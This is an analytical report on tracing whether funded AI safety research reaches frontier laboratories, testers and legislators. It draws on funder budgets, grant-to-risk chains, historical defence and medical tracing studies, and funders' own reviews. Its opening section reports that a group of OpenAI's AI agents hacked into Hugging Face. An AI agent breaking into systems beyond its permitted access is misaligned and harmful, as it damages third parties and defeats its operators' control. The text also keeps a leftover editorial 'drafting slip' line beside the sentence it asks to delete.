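# Tracing whether funded AI safety research is used by frontier laboratories and governments

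## What funders want to trace, and the steps from a grant to a change in practice

AI safety research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and to find and limit the harm these systems could cause. AI companies do some of this research themselves. They also pay outside researchers, as do foundations and government programmes, hoping the results will reach the people who build, test and regulate AI. Tracing means finding out whether the results reached those people.

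In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, and OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, a non-profit funded by the foundation Coefficient Giving (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). To learn what its money changed, the foundation can now ask whether OpenAI would have found another investigator without that funding, and whether OpenAI will run its tests differently because of what Redwood found.

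A grantee, such as Redwood, is a person or organisation whose work a funder paid for. A frontier laboratory, such as OpenAI, is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Uptake is the use of research by those who make decisions about AI systems, such as laboratories, government testers and legislators. Outsiders rarely see this happen, so they look for traces, which are observable signs of uptake like a citation, a reported test score, a clause in a law or a hire.

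### The funders and where their money comes from

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gives away money mainly for Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (bringing new people and organisations into the field) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Totals depend on which teams one counts. *Coefficient Giving*, a notice for trainees published by the research fellowship MATS, puts the technical AI safety team's grants at over $150 million in 2025. Individual grants have grown too. The foundation's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment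 research organisation under Geoffrey Irving.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend and to stay under human control. The fund began with £15 million and grew to £27 million in February 2026. The Institute reports that it received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60 (*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). Grants run from £50,000 to £1 million. The UK government promised a second round for the summer in a press release (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*), but the Institute now thinks a similar programme is unlikely in 2026 (*The Alignment Project*).

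The AI Safety Fund is smaller, at a little over $10 million since October 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has run it directly since the fund's first administrator announced its own closure in 2025. In December 2025 the fund gave more than $5 million to 11 of over 100 applicants, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

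A panel of evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises one donor, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The panel recommended $34.33 million in 2025, above the $10–20 million it had planned, according to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). For 2026, SFF expects to distribute $20–40 million, though part will go to climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement.

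Two other channels, the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund, often fund individuals and very small teams, mostly with private donors' money. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants from pooled donations. Manifund runs a website where applicants post proposals publicly, and donors, or people they have given a budget to, choose which ones to fund.

Laboratories pay directly into two of these funds. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as supporters, alongside Tallinn and several foundations. The Alignment Project is funded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, public bodies and philanthropies, and OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total. Business Today reported that OpenAI said its contribution would not influence how the fund selects projects. However, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application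 Guidance* let each funder in the coalition score first-round applications by its own criteria. It also set November 2025 for the decisions, three months before OpenAI announced its contribution, so OpenAI probably did not help choose the 60 projects. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services backed the fund from the start and could have helped choose them.

The donors' own wealth also ties them to AI companies. Tuna and Moskovitz hold no stake in OpenAI, but their stake in Anthropic was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025. They had moved it into a non-profit vehicle early that year, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", as Tuna put it in Forbes India's *Change agents*. Tallinn led the 2021 funding round in which Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy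 if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Stan concludes that the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends on what those companies are worth.

These ties affect how to interpret the research's uptake, though they do not show that anyone has distorted the research. A company's use of a test it helped to commission is weaker evidence that the test can persuade a sceptical outsider than use by a company that did not help pay for it.

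### From a grant to a change in risk

One of the AI Safety Fund's December 2025 grants went to SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. In the following sequence, everything after the award is invented for illustration.

1. *Grant.* The fund pays SecureBio.
2. *Output.* SecureBio's researchers finish a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and publish it.
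3. *Awareness.* A safety team at a laboratory reads about the benchmark.
4. *Trial.* The team runs it on one model.
5. *Routine use.* The team runs it on every new model before release.
6. *Change in decision.* A high score leads managers to delay a release or add a safeguard.
7. *Change in risk.* Someone who would have misused the model fails to do so.

Uptake in the strict sense begins at the trial. Most traces come from two kinds of document that laboratories publish, system cards and safety frameworks. A system card accompanies a model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each trace gives direct evidence about one link between neighbouring steps.

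| Link | Trace that bears on it | What the trace leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Grant to output | A published benchmark, or a final report to the funder | Whether anyone outside the project has read it |
| Output to awareness | A citation in a system card | Whether the laboratory tried the benchmark |
| Awareness to trial | A score for one model | Whether the laboratory will run it again |
| Trial to routine use | Scores for successive models, or a requirement in a safety framework | Whether any score could alter a release |
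| Routine use to decision | A delay or new safeguard, with the score given as the reason | Whether managers had other sufficient reasons |
| Decision to risk | None that anyone can observe directly | How much harm the decision prevented |

A trace often shows that earlier links held, since a laboratory that reports a benchmark score must have known of the benchmark. It is much weaker evidence that later links will hold. Nobody has measured how often each link holds, but if each of the six had a 50% chance, given that the one before it held, a new grant would have a 1 in 64 chance of lowering risk. A citation would show that the first two links had held, raising the chance to 1 in 16. A reported score would raise it to 1 in 8, and proof of routine use would still raise it only to 1 in 4.

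Actual cases are less orderly. A paper can change a manager's mind without a trial, and a researcher can bring a method to a laboratory by taking a job there. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI used an outside evaluator, an organisation other than the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's safety work. This is evidence of a trial, meaning one use on one occasion, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI will use outside evaluators routinely.

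Even the first step, linking a grant to the work it funded, can be hard. The AI Safety Fund pays for named projects, so a tracer knows which output to look for, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly gives "general support", which isn't tied to any particular output. The size of a grant can also be unclear. Stan reports a grant of $36 million to Redwood, while Coefficient Giving describes more than $70 million over two years. The figures would agree if Stan's covers only one year.

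### Cause, credit and the direction of the search

Even if a tracer has confirmed every link up to a decision, the grant may have made no difference, because SecureBio might have built the same benchmark with someone else's money, or the laboratory might have written a similar one itself. The effect of the grant is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which is called the counterfactual. A trace doesn't record the counterfactual, so people have to infer it, for instance from whether other funders had already turned the project down.

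Claims about credit are therefore of two kinds, attribution and contribution. Attribution assigns an outcome, or a share of it, to a particular grant or funder, so it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the funding. Contribution is the weaker claim that a grant was one of the causes, with no share stated. When funders overlap, most can honestly claim only contribution. SecureBio, for example, had a grant from the AI Safety Fund and a 2025 recommendation of $754,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit, also appears on both funds' lists, with $919,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tallinn's money supports both funds and so reaches the same grantees by two routes, which makes the credit harder to divide.

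A search can also run forward or backward. Forward tracing starts from a grant and looks for its later effects. It includes grants that led nowhere, but a tracer who stops after two years will miss effects that appear in the fifth, and any tracer can miss effects in places nobody thought to look. Backward tracing starts from a practice or a law and looks for the research behind it. The use is certain from the start, but someone who studies only adopted methods never sees the failures and so cannot say how often grants succeed.

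### Why uptake stands in for the outcome

Funders want to reduce risk, but nobody can observe risk directly. The disasters they most fear are rare or have never happened, so we would expect a year without one if the grants had worked, and quite possibly even if they had all achieved nothing. The benefits also come late. Much of the Alignment Project's research is for future systems, on the reasoning that methods that work on today's models may fail on stronger ones. But Coefficient Giving's head of AI grantmaking thinks that transformative AI, meaning AI with very large effects on society, could arrive within a few years. A funder with that view has little time to wait for final outcomes before choosing its next grants.

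Uptake can become visible within months or a few years, and some of it happens in public. It is also closer to the goal than money spent. Coefficient Giving treats its spending only as a proxy, a sign that it is finding opportunities it likes.

Adoption can still mislead funders about the value of research, since a laboratory may adopt a test because it is cheap and unlikely to block a release. The opposite error, dismissing useful research because no laboratory has adopted it, matters most for theory.

 

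(Drafting slip: please delete the previous sentence, which begins "The opposite error". The text continues here.)

Funders can also make the opposite error of writing off research because no laboratory has used it yet. OpenAI, explaining its gift to the Alignment Project, said that outside teams can explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap". Such work will show few early signs of use, even if it later proves essential. A funder that rewarded only uptake would gradually come to fund what the laboratories already wanted.

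The UK AI Security Institute asks about uptake before it awards a grant. Applicants had to outline "pathways for impact", including how they would share or apply their findings, and to consider how the work fits the needs of industry or regulators. Shortlisted applicants then refined a theory of change, a written account of the steps by which a project should reach its goal. Grantees report on milestones to receive their monthly payments, and when the project ends they submit a report on findings, deliverables and "overall impact". This is usually too soon to report on more than the first of those steps.

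### Three uses of tracing, and the proof each needs

Funders need the least proof when choosing their next grants. They will give the money to someone, so they only need to judge which applicants are more promising, and they can correct mistakes in the next round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators each draw a curve for every applicant, showing how much good they expect from each further dollar. Past uptake is one input to that estimate. Evaluators also have little time. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who evaluates applicants for the fund, admitted in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025) that "substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable". Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation, when the institute did not yet exist and so had no past uptake to trace.

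Accounting to donors requires stronger evidence, because a donor or taxpayer cannot question the grantee, and everyone who supplies the account gains from a flattering one. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a warning from Oliver Habryka, who runs a new platform for pooling donations, that applicants have reason to pitch themselves aggressively, which often makes evaluation "adversarial". A funder faces a similar temptation when it reports to its own donors, so its claims need traces that a stranger can check. It should claim only that a grant contributed to a change, unless it has evidence about what would have happened without the grant.

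Learning which kinds of work get used, such as whether benchmarks reach laboratories more often than theory does, requires tracing every grant with the same effort, including the failures. A collection of success stories can't show this, however well documented they are. The Alignment Project's first round offers an unusual opportunity because its 60 projects went through one selection process, and roughly 40 other proposals were shortlisted but not funded. Following both groups would give a rough picture of what would have happened without the grants, though the reviewers presumably funded the proposals they thought stronger, and some of the unfunded teams will have found money elsewhere.

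## Earlier studies that traced research into use in defence, medicine and universities

Funders of defence, medical and university research tried to trace its use decades before anyone funded AI safety research. Some of their studies reached opposite conclusions about which research proves useful, and much of the disagreement came from differences in their methods.

### Two backward traces that disagreed

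In the mid-1960s the US Department of Defense wanted to know whether its research budget was producing better weapons. Its Project Hindsight traced 20 weapon systems and other military equipment back to the research behind them. The 20 included missiles, torpedoes, a cargo aircraft and a navigation satellite. Colonel Raymond Isenson directed the project under Chalmers Sherwin, a senior research official in the department.

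*Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), the project's final report, describes how each team compared a system with an older one built for roughly the same job and listed the parts that used knowledge not used in the older one. The team asked the engineers where each idea had come from, then asked the people they named, and so on back to the originator. The teams counted "Events", each defined as the appearance of a new idea and the work that first tested it.

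Teams had about three months per system and looked only at work done after 1945. They recorded 710 events, perhaps a third to a half of what a more thorough search would have found. Sherwin and Isenson classed 91% of events as technology and 9% as science. Only two events (0.3%) came from undirected science, research done to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem.

Many scientists objected. Federal officials also doubted that the result showed much about basic research in general, though they were considering a similar study of their own, according to *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*, a news report in Physics Today.

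The National Science Foundation, a government agency that funds basic research, commissioned a study that reached the opposite conclusion. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traced five innovations: magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in electronics), the video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a way of trapping unstable molecules in frozen gas so that chemists can study them. The researchers charted the history of each innovation and sorted its key events into research with no application in view, research with one in view, and development work. Most were research with no application in view.

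TRACES looked back much further than Hindsight, and Hindsight's data suggest that this mattered. Basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a weapon system, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. The systems Hindsight studied were developed mostly in the 1950s and early 1960s, so a window that opened in 1945 left little time for undirected research to reach them. Hindsight's events already thin out more than five years before a system's development, and defenders of the shorter window argue that looking further back might therefore have added few. This argument is weakened by the use of interviews, which turn up fewer old events anyway because people forget, retire and die.

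The studies also counted different things. Hindsight compared a newer system with an older one, which excluded whatever the two had in common, including the physics that every engineer learned at university. Its final report acknowledges this, describing education as a major payoff of undirected research and warning readers not to draw conclusions about the value of the whole stock of knowledge. TRACES charted the scientific background of each innovation, so older science had a better chance of appearing. Counting events also gives them equal weight, so the invention of the transistor counted the same as a modest improvement to a missile part.

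Each study's findings suited its sponsor. The Department of Defense was told that 95% of the new knowledge in its weapons came from work it had funded directly or indirectly, although its share of national research spending would have suggested about 60%. The National Science Foundation was told that innovation depends on the kind of research it funds. Neither result shows that anyone distorted the evidence, but the choice of cases alone can bias a study. Two of the five innovations in TRACES, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are tools for scientists, so their origins in science are unsurprising.

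### One satellite, two time windows

The navigation satellite in Hindsight shows how much the window matters. In October 1957 William Guier and George Weiffenbach, physicists at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, began working out how to calculate a satellite's orbit from its Doppler shift, the change in the frequency of its radio signal as it approaches and then recedes. Hindsight's final report uses this work as its example of an event. The table lists it with five other contributions, chosen as illustrations from many more.

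| Contribution | Year | Practical aim at the time | Window from 1945 | Window from 1840 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian Doppler describes the effect | 1842 | None | Out | In |
| James Clerk Maxwell publishes his theory of electromagnetic waves | 1865 | None | Out | In |
| Heinrich Hertz produces radio waves | 1887 | None | Out | In |
| Bell Laboratories makes a practical solar cell | 1954 | Power for remote telephone equipment | In | In |
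| Guier and Weiffenbach calculate an orbit | 1957 | Satellite tracking | In | In |
| Frank McClure reverses the calculation, to locate a receiver on Earth | 1958 | Navigation for submarines | In | In |

Starting the trace in 1840 instead of 1945 raises the number of contributions counted from three to six, and the number that came from undirected science from none to three.

The other choices also change the answer. Guier and Weiffenbach started out of curiosity about the signal from Sputnik, the first satellite, so another judge might call their work undirected. The undirected share would then be a third with the short window and two thirds with the long one. If the tracer instead keeps the long window and the original labels but adds Hindsight's comparison rule, the older system could be Loran, a network of radio stations on shore. Loran also depended on the work of Maxwell and Hertz, so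 their contributions drop out, leaving one undirected contribution in four. The share can therefore range from zero to two thirds depending on these choices, without any factual error.

### Key papers behind medical advances

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two American medical researchers, asked the same question about medicine in a 1976 article in Science. They started with the top ten clinical advances in treating heart and lung disease, as chosen by physicians, and worked back to the articles they judged essential to those advances. They concluded that 62% of these articles came from basic research, and that 41% reported work that had no clinical aim at the time.

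The gap between the two figures means that at least 21% of the key articles were both basic and clinically aimed, so "basic" here described the kind of work, not the researcher's purpose. Hindsight's "undirected" did describe purpose, which makes the 41% the better figure to compare with Hindsight's 0.3%. The comparison is still loose, because Hindsight counted events and Comroe and Dripps counted articles.

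Their design can show that some important treatments drew on work done with no patient in mind. Like Hindsight, TRACES and any other backward trace, it leaves out the failures, so it can't show that basic research is more likely than clinical research to prove useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists publish 900 basic articles and 100 clinical ones, and that 62 of the basic articles and 38 of the clinical ones become key. Basic research supplies most of the key articles, yet a basic article has about a 7% chance of becoming key, compared with 38% for a clinical article.

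Comroe and Dripps also decided for themselves which articles were essential, and they were arguing for the support of biomedical science, as their title said. The argument over their study lasted for decades. Smith's *Comroe and Dripps revisited* (1987) returned to it in the British Medical Journal, and Speaking of Research's *In defense of “The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science”* (2010) answered a critic who had attacked it in a panel discussion. UK Research Council spending on basic research rose from £444 million in 1991/92 to £769 million in 1998/99, and supporters of such spending often cited Comroe and Dripps. Nobody can say how much of the rise, if any, the article caused, because the citations show only that people found it useful in an argument.

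### Following health research forward

In the 1990s Martin Buxton and Stephen Hanney of Brunel University in London developed the Payback Framework, which reviewers use to follow health research forward from a grant. It sorts the benefits into five categories:

- *Knowledge*, such as journal articles.
- *Benefits to future research*, such as trained researchers and better-targeted questions.
- *Benefits to policy and product development*, such as a clinical guideline that draws on the findings.
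- *Benefits to health and the health service*, such as longer lives or cheaper treatment.
- *Wider economic benefits*, such as sales of a new product or fewer working days lost to illness.

The framework also sets out the stages at which to look for them. A reviewer begins with how people identified the topic, then examines the inputs to the project, the research itself and its primary outputs, mainly articles and trained people. Secondary outputs follow when policymakers or companies use the findings. The last two stages are adoption by doctors and patients, and the final outcomes. Buxton and Hanney also marked two interfaces where researchers deal with the outside world, one when the funder specifies and selects the project and the other when the researchers disseminate the results. The model allows for feedback, since a problem in a clinic can start a new project.

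A funder that reviews all its grants in this way can see where projects stall. If thirty projects produced good articles but no change in policy, the problem is different than if they had never produced an article. The categories also keep a reviewer from dismissing a project that trained useful people but changed no guideline. However, the results can't be added into a total, because there is no agreed way to weigh a trained researcher against a new guideline.

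The main weakness is that reviewers usually stop too early. Estimates suggest that biomedical research takes 15–20 years to affect health, and few funders wait that long to review a grant. After five years, a reviewer will mostly find articles and trained people. The health benefits are not yet known at that point, but they can easily be recorded as "none" in a table of results.

### Case studies written to win money

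Public funding bodies use the Research Excellence Framework, a periodic assessment of UK university research, to decide how to share out money. In 2014 impact outside academia counted for a fifth of the assessment, the first time anyone had tied research funding to impact across a whole national system. Each four-page impact case study described the research, gave references to it, set out its effects and listed sources who could corroborate them. Expert panels graded the case studies on the reach and significance of the effects. About £1.6 billion of public funding over five years depended on the grades.

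Universities and colleges submitted 6,975 case studies. *The nature, scale and beneficiaries of research impact* (King's College London and Digital Science, 2015) analysed the 6,679 that the institutions had not withheld in full as confidential. It used software that groups documents by the words they share, and sorted the effects into 60 topics. The largest topic, informing government policy, had 1,233 case studies. The report also counted 3,709 "unique pathways to impact", each a different combination of research field, assessment panel and topic. This number shows how varied the case studies were, not how research travelled from a university to its users.

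The analysts had hoped to estimate a return on investment, but the case studies contained about 70,000 numbers in incompatible units. The most promising cases used the quality-adjusted life year, which equals one year of perfect health. Only 25 mentioned it, and only 11 of those gave enough information to put a money value on a health gain. After adding outside information and reconciling different prices for a year of healthy life, the analysts estimated the total at roughly £2 billion for 2008 to 2012. They called this figure very crude and concluded that robust measures of impact were unlikely.

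The time window also affected this study's results. The analysts estimated that research took three to nine years to have an effect, much less than the usual estimates for medicine. They calculated the delay by finding the date before which the oldest quarter of the cited references fell and subtracting it from 2010. The rules allowed only research from 1993 onwards, with few exceptions, and only effects between 2008 and mid-2013, so the study could include few of the longest delays. The analysts warned that the figures reflected how the assessment worked.

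The bigger problem is that universities chose their own cases, wrote them up to win funding and left out effects that they thought the panels might not accept. King's College London and Digital Science found the tone "universally positive". The panels rated 84% of the case studies in the top two of four grades, but this is weak evidence about typical university research, because universities did not submit typical projects. The collection is better evidence of the kinds of use that research can have, and anyone tracing that use later can start by checking the corroborating sources.

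### Choosing a design

Anyone who traces research, in AI safety or elsewhere, has to settle four things that these studies settled differently.

| Study | Starting point | Time window | Sampling rule | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | Weapons in use or development | From 1945 | A balanced mix of equipment | The department's own scientists and engineers |
| TRACES | Five innovations | Much longer than Hindsight's | Innovations of major importance | Researchers under contract to a funder of basic research |
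| Comroe and Dripps | Ten clinical advances | No fixed limit | Physicians' choices | The two authors, with advisers |
| Payback Framework | Grants | From the grant to the date of the review | Set by each funder | Reviewers, often relying on the grantees' accounts |
| 2014 impact case studies | Effects that universities claimed | Research from 1993, effects from 2008 | Universities' choices | Expert panels |

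A study should start from the grants if it asks how often they lead to use, and from a safety test that a laboratory has adopted if it asks what the laboratory needed in order to adopt it. Doing both on a small scale is a useful check. If tracing backward from the test leads to a grant that was marked as unused when tracing forward, the forward review missed something, perhaps because the laboratory absorbed the work without citing it.

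Tracers should set the time window before looking at the results, and compare grants at the same age. A 2022 grant has had more time to influence a laboratory than a 2025 grant, so a raw comparison will favour older programmes. Reporting the result at two or three cut-off dates, as in the satellite example, also shows readers how much the result depends on the date chosen.

If tracing every grant would cost too much, the safest substitute is to trace a random sample. A funder may still want to study its most striking successes in depth, and methods such as process tracing and contribution analysis can test whether a grant helped to cause them.

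Hindsight used the department's own staff as judges, partly because its pilot studies suggested that companies would tell a government agency more than they would tell a contractor. Insiders in AI laboratories also know things that outsiders can't find in published documents, but they and the grantees often gain from a flattering account. One solution is for insiders to supply the evidence and outsiders to classify it. Two outsiders should classify each case separately and publish how often they disagreed, because cases like Guier and Weiffenbach's have no single correct label.

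## What funders and grantees report in their own reviews

Funders of AI safety research have published few reviews as systematic as the health studies that use the Payback Framework. They have mostly published letters, blog posts and fundraising appeals, written by people who gave or received the money. Whether failures appear in them depends largely on how the writers chose their cases.

### Whole cohorts and chosen cases

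In 2021 the researcher Nuño Sempere reviewed 23 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made in 2018 and 2019. He judged 11 of them at least as successful as expected and six disappointing, and found too little information to judge the other six. He measured success against what a funder could have expected at the start, not by whether a laboratory used the work. The grants also predate ChatGPT, so his proportions may not hold for today's much larger field.

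Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, also tried to cover every grantee. He runs a small-grants programme across many fields, and in 2025 he asked the grantees from its first two rounds for updates. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, published on his blog, contains their replies and his comments. It shows where grantees did not reply, including two of the first 11 entries. It also includes ambiguous results. For example, a campaign for a new voting system in Seattle lost, but the city council's rival proposal unexpectedly passed, and Alexander wondered whether that made the grant a success.

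Two of those 11 grants led to work on AI safety. One paid for software to check the designs of drug trials. After GPT-4 came out, the team switched to AI safety, and two of its members later worked at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. The other grant helped someone interview for a professorship, and that person now leads AI safety research at a university. A reviewer who checked only the original aim of the first grant would have missed its connection to Anthropic. This method's weakness is that grantees describe their own results.

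Manifund gives budgets to experts, called regrantors, who use them to make grants. It has reviewed some of these grants twice, choosing cases by different rules each time. In *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025), Jesse Richardson, who had recently joined the staff, picked three grants he liked and three he thought fitted the programme badly. He favours early, quick grants that larger funders might miss. The three poor fits went to organisations that already had money or backing, and Manifund's Austin Chen added that these grants were not necessarily bad. One of them gave $250,000 to an online magazine about AI run by the regrantor's own organisation. The regrantor objected that the magazine was only weeks old.

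The second review is part of an appeal for donations. Manifund (2026) describes six successes and argues that a few successes can prove the programme's value because giving is "hits-based". Staff asked an AI tool to rank all past grants, then used its top five and its eighth choice. The grants described add up to about $741,000, or 14% of the $5.2 million that Manifund's regrantors have had to spend. Manifund doesn't discuss what the other 86% achieved, but it links to a full list of grants, so an outsider could find out.

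In Coefficient Giving's annual review, the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), chief executive Berger admits that he struggled for years to describe the foundation's track record crisply. He now estimates that its global health work has saved over 100,000 lives, while for AI safety he claims that the foundation "jumpstarted the field". His main example is the fellowship MATS, which received $250,000 in 2019, when students linked to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative were running it as a side project. MATS now trains cohorts of around 100 and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger discloses that his wife joined MATS's staff in December 2025.

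MATS is one case, but the foundation's technical safety team made more than 200 grants in 2025 alone. When he discusses AI safety, Berger concedes that this team started slowly in 2024, but he doesn't name a grant that failed. The foundation's later update on its AI and biosecurity work is mostly about new spending. In it, Coefficient Giving announces larger grants to Redwood and to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. It praises Redwood for pioneering research agendas and Epoch AI as a public source of truth.

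An organization can admit failure plainly and briefly. *Giving Tuesday* (Zvi, 2026) includes a fundraising letter from Balsa Research, a think tank Zvi founded that seeks to reform American shipping law. Balsa told donors that it had paid two academic teams about $60,000 without meaningful results so far, explained what it had misjudged, and said that it had moved more of its research in-house.

### From $143,000 to a share of $160 million

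Manifund's favourite success began in August 2023 with $143,200 for Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues. The money came from four of Manifund's 14 regrantors, people it had recently given budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each to make grants. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had mentored Hoogland at MATS, gave the most.

Hoogland's team planned six months of work on developmental interpretability, an attempt to understand neural networks by studying how their internal structure forms during training. The researchers were especially interested in phase transitions, which are abrupt changes in that structure, and drew on a mathematical account of learning called singular learning theory. According to Richardson, success meant finding out whether this approach was worth pursuing. He thinks the answer was yes, though he says he is not well placed to judge.

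The team launched an organisation called Timaeus that October. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) reports that Timaeus's later funding grew: $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in late 2023, more from both funders in 2024, and grants of $2 million and $1.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, the alignment organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

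Manifund treats this history as if Timaeus had been a start-up and the donors had bought shares:

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023.
2. It deserves 20% of the credit for Resolution's grant, or $32 million.
3. $32 million is about 53 times $599,700.
4. The regrantors' $143,000 would therefore have grown to about $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million budget for all of Manifund's regranting.

The 20% is a guess, which Manifund presents as conservative because roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. The stake would be worth about $19 million at a 50% share, and less than the regranting budget at any share under about 14%.

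The calculation also leaves out dilution. When a start-up sells new shares, its earlier investors own a smaller part of it. Manifund assumes that Timaeus would have sold the same fraction of its equity every year but doesn't specify the fraction. If it were 20%, the three rounds from 2024 to 2026 would have left the first donors with 51% of their original stake (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The $7.6 million would shrink to $3.9 million, and the Timaeus grant would no longer pay for the whole programme.

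Even with better inputs, the result would be hard to interpret. An investor's shares are worth what someone will pay for them, which depends on expected profits. The $160 million is a cost Coefficient Giving has accepted in the hope of results, so a research group scores higher on this measure the more it costs to fund.

The regrantors picked a team, Timaeus, that larger funders later supported. It is less clear whether those funders would have found Timaeus anyway. Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have raised its later money regardless, and credits Manifund with getting it started several months sooner and with more financial security. Hoogland agrees that it started several months sooner, but believes the regrantors' public support also played a significant part in winning the later grants.

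None of this is uptake, because a funder doesn't build, test or regulate AI systems. According to the copy at Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*, Coefficient Giving made its January 2025 grants because the work "could lead to valuable applications in AI alignment", which is a forecast. The closest thing to laboratory use in Manifund's accounts is a series of talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The talks are evidence of awareness, but not that anyone tried the method. Someone at Anthropic already knew of the work before the grant, because Hubinger, who funded it, worked there.

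### Signs of success in the reviews

The table counts signs of influence in 15 entries: six from each of Manifund's two reviews, MATS from Berger's letter, and the two AI safety cases among Alexander's first 11 updates. Timaeus and the newsletter ChinaTalk appear in both Manifund reviews, so the 15 entries describe 13 cases. A sign counts only if it came after the grant, and one entry can have several signs.

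| Sign reported | Manifund 2026 (6) | Richardson 2025 (6) | Berger's letter (1) | ACX updates (2) | Total (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later funding | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Publication, dataset or tool | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Use by a laboratory | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Use in policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Job in a laboratory, government or university | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Some policymakers read ChinaTalk, which covers technology and US–China relations, but neither review includes an example of a policy that ChinaTalk changed. The sample is also small, and Manifund supplied most of it.

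Later funding appears three times as often as use by a laboratory, perhaps because funders can see it most easily. But funders also watch one another, and Manifund thinks that public comments by Hubinger and another regrantor probably helped Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If so, the second grant partly reflects the first and shouldn't count as a separate judgement that the research was good. thezvi advises donors to use their own local knowledge, partly to avoid such cascades.

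Accounts of later funding can also be exaggerated. In 2024 Gavin Leech sought $8,000 to $17,000 to update a survey of AI safety research. By Richardson's account, he received $9,000 from regrantors, $12,000 from other donors on Manifund and $5,000 from Coefficient Giving. Manifund later wrote that the regrant led Coefficient Giving "to fund the rest", although other donors had given more than twice as much as Coefficient Giving.

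All three cases of laboratory use come from the review that set out to find successes. Neuronpedia received $2,500 and later built interpretability tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. Apollo Research tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, but it had already raised $2 million elsewhere when Manifund's regrantors gave it $335,000. Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness, received $7,200 for five weeks of work, time he would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which evaluated the welfare of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch". Of the three cases, his is the most persuasive evidence that the grant itself made a difference, because the sum was small and he could describe what he would have done without it.

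### Scoring rules and the search for hits

Critics say that the major AI safety funders choose grants too informally and seldom check how they turned out. Many public agencies and conventional foundations publish scoring sheets that set a fixed number of points for each criterion and list what an applicant must show to earn them. Coefficient Giving publishes the considerations behind its AI governance grants, such as track record and cost-effectiveness, but weighs them by overall judgement. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers score each application from −5 to +5 without a shared rule for what earns a 3. Rejected applicants have complained of short letters that contain no scores. Brown argues in *The Unfinished Work of Choosing Well* that philanthropy in general needs to pay more attention to how funders make judgements.

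A written standard would help with tracing as well as fairness. If a funder never recorded what it expected from a grant, it can later count almost any event as a success, and its staff can't learn whether their predictions were accurate.

Grantmakers object that applicants would tailor their work to the score, for instance by holding pointless meetings with officials if meetings earned points. They also say that a scoring sheet works only if there is an application to score. *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, a post by a member of the foundation's technical safety team, rejects the picture of grantmakers sorting through a pile of proposals. Berger similarly says that many of the foundation's best grants required staff to recruit a founder first.

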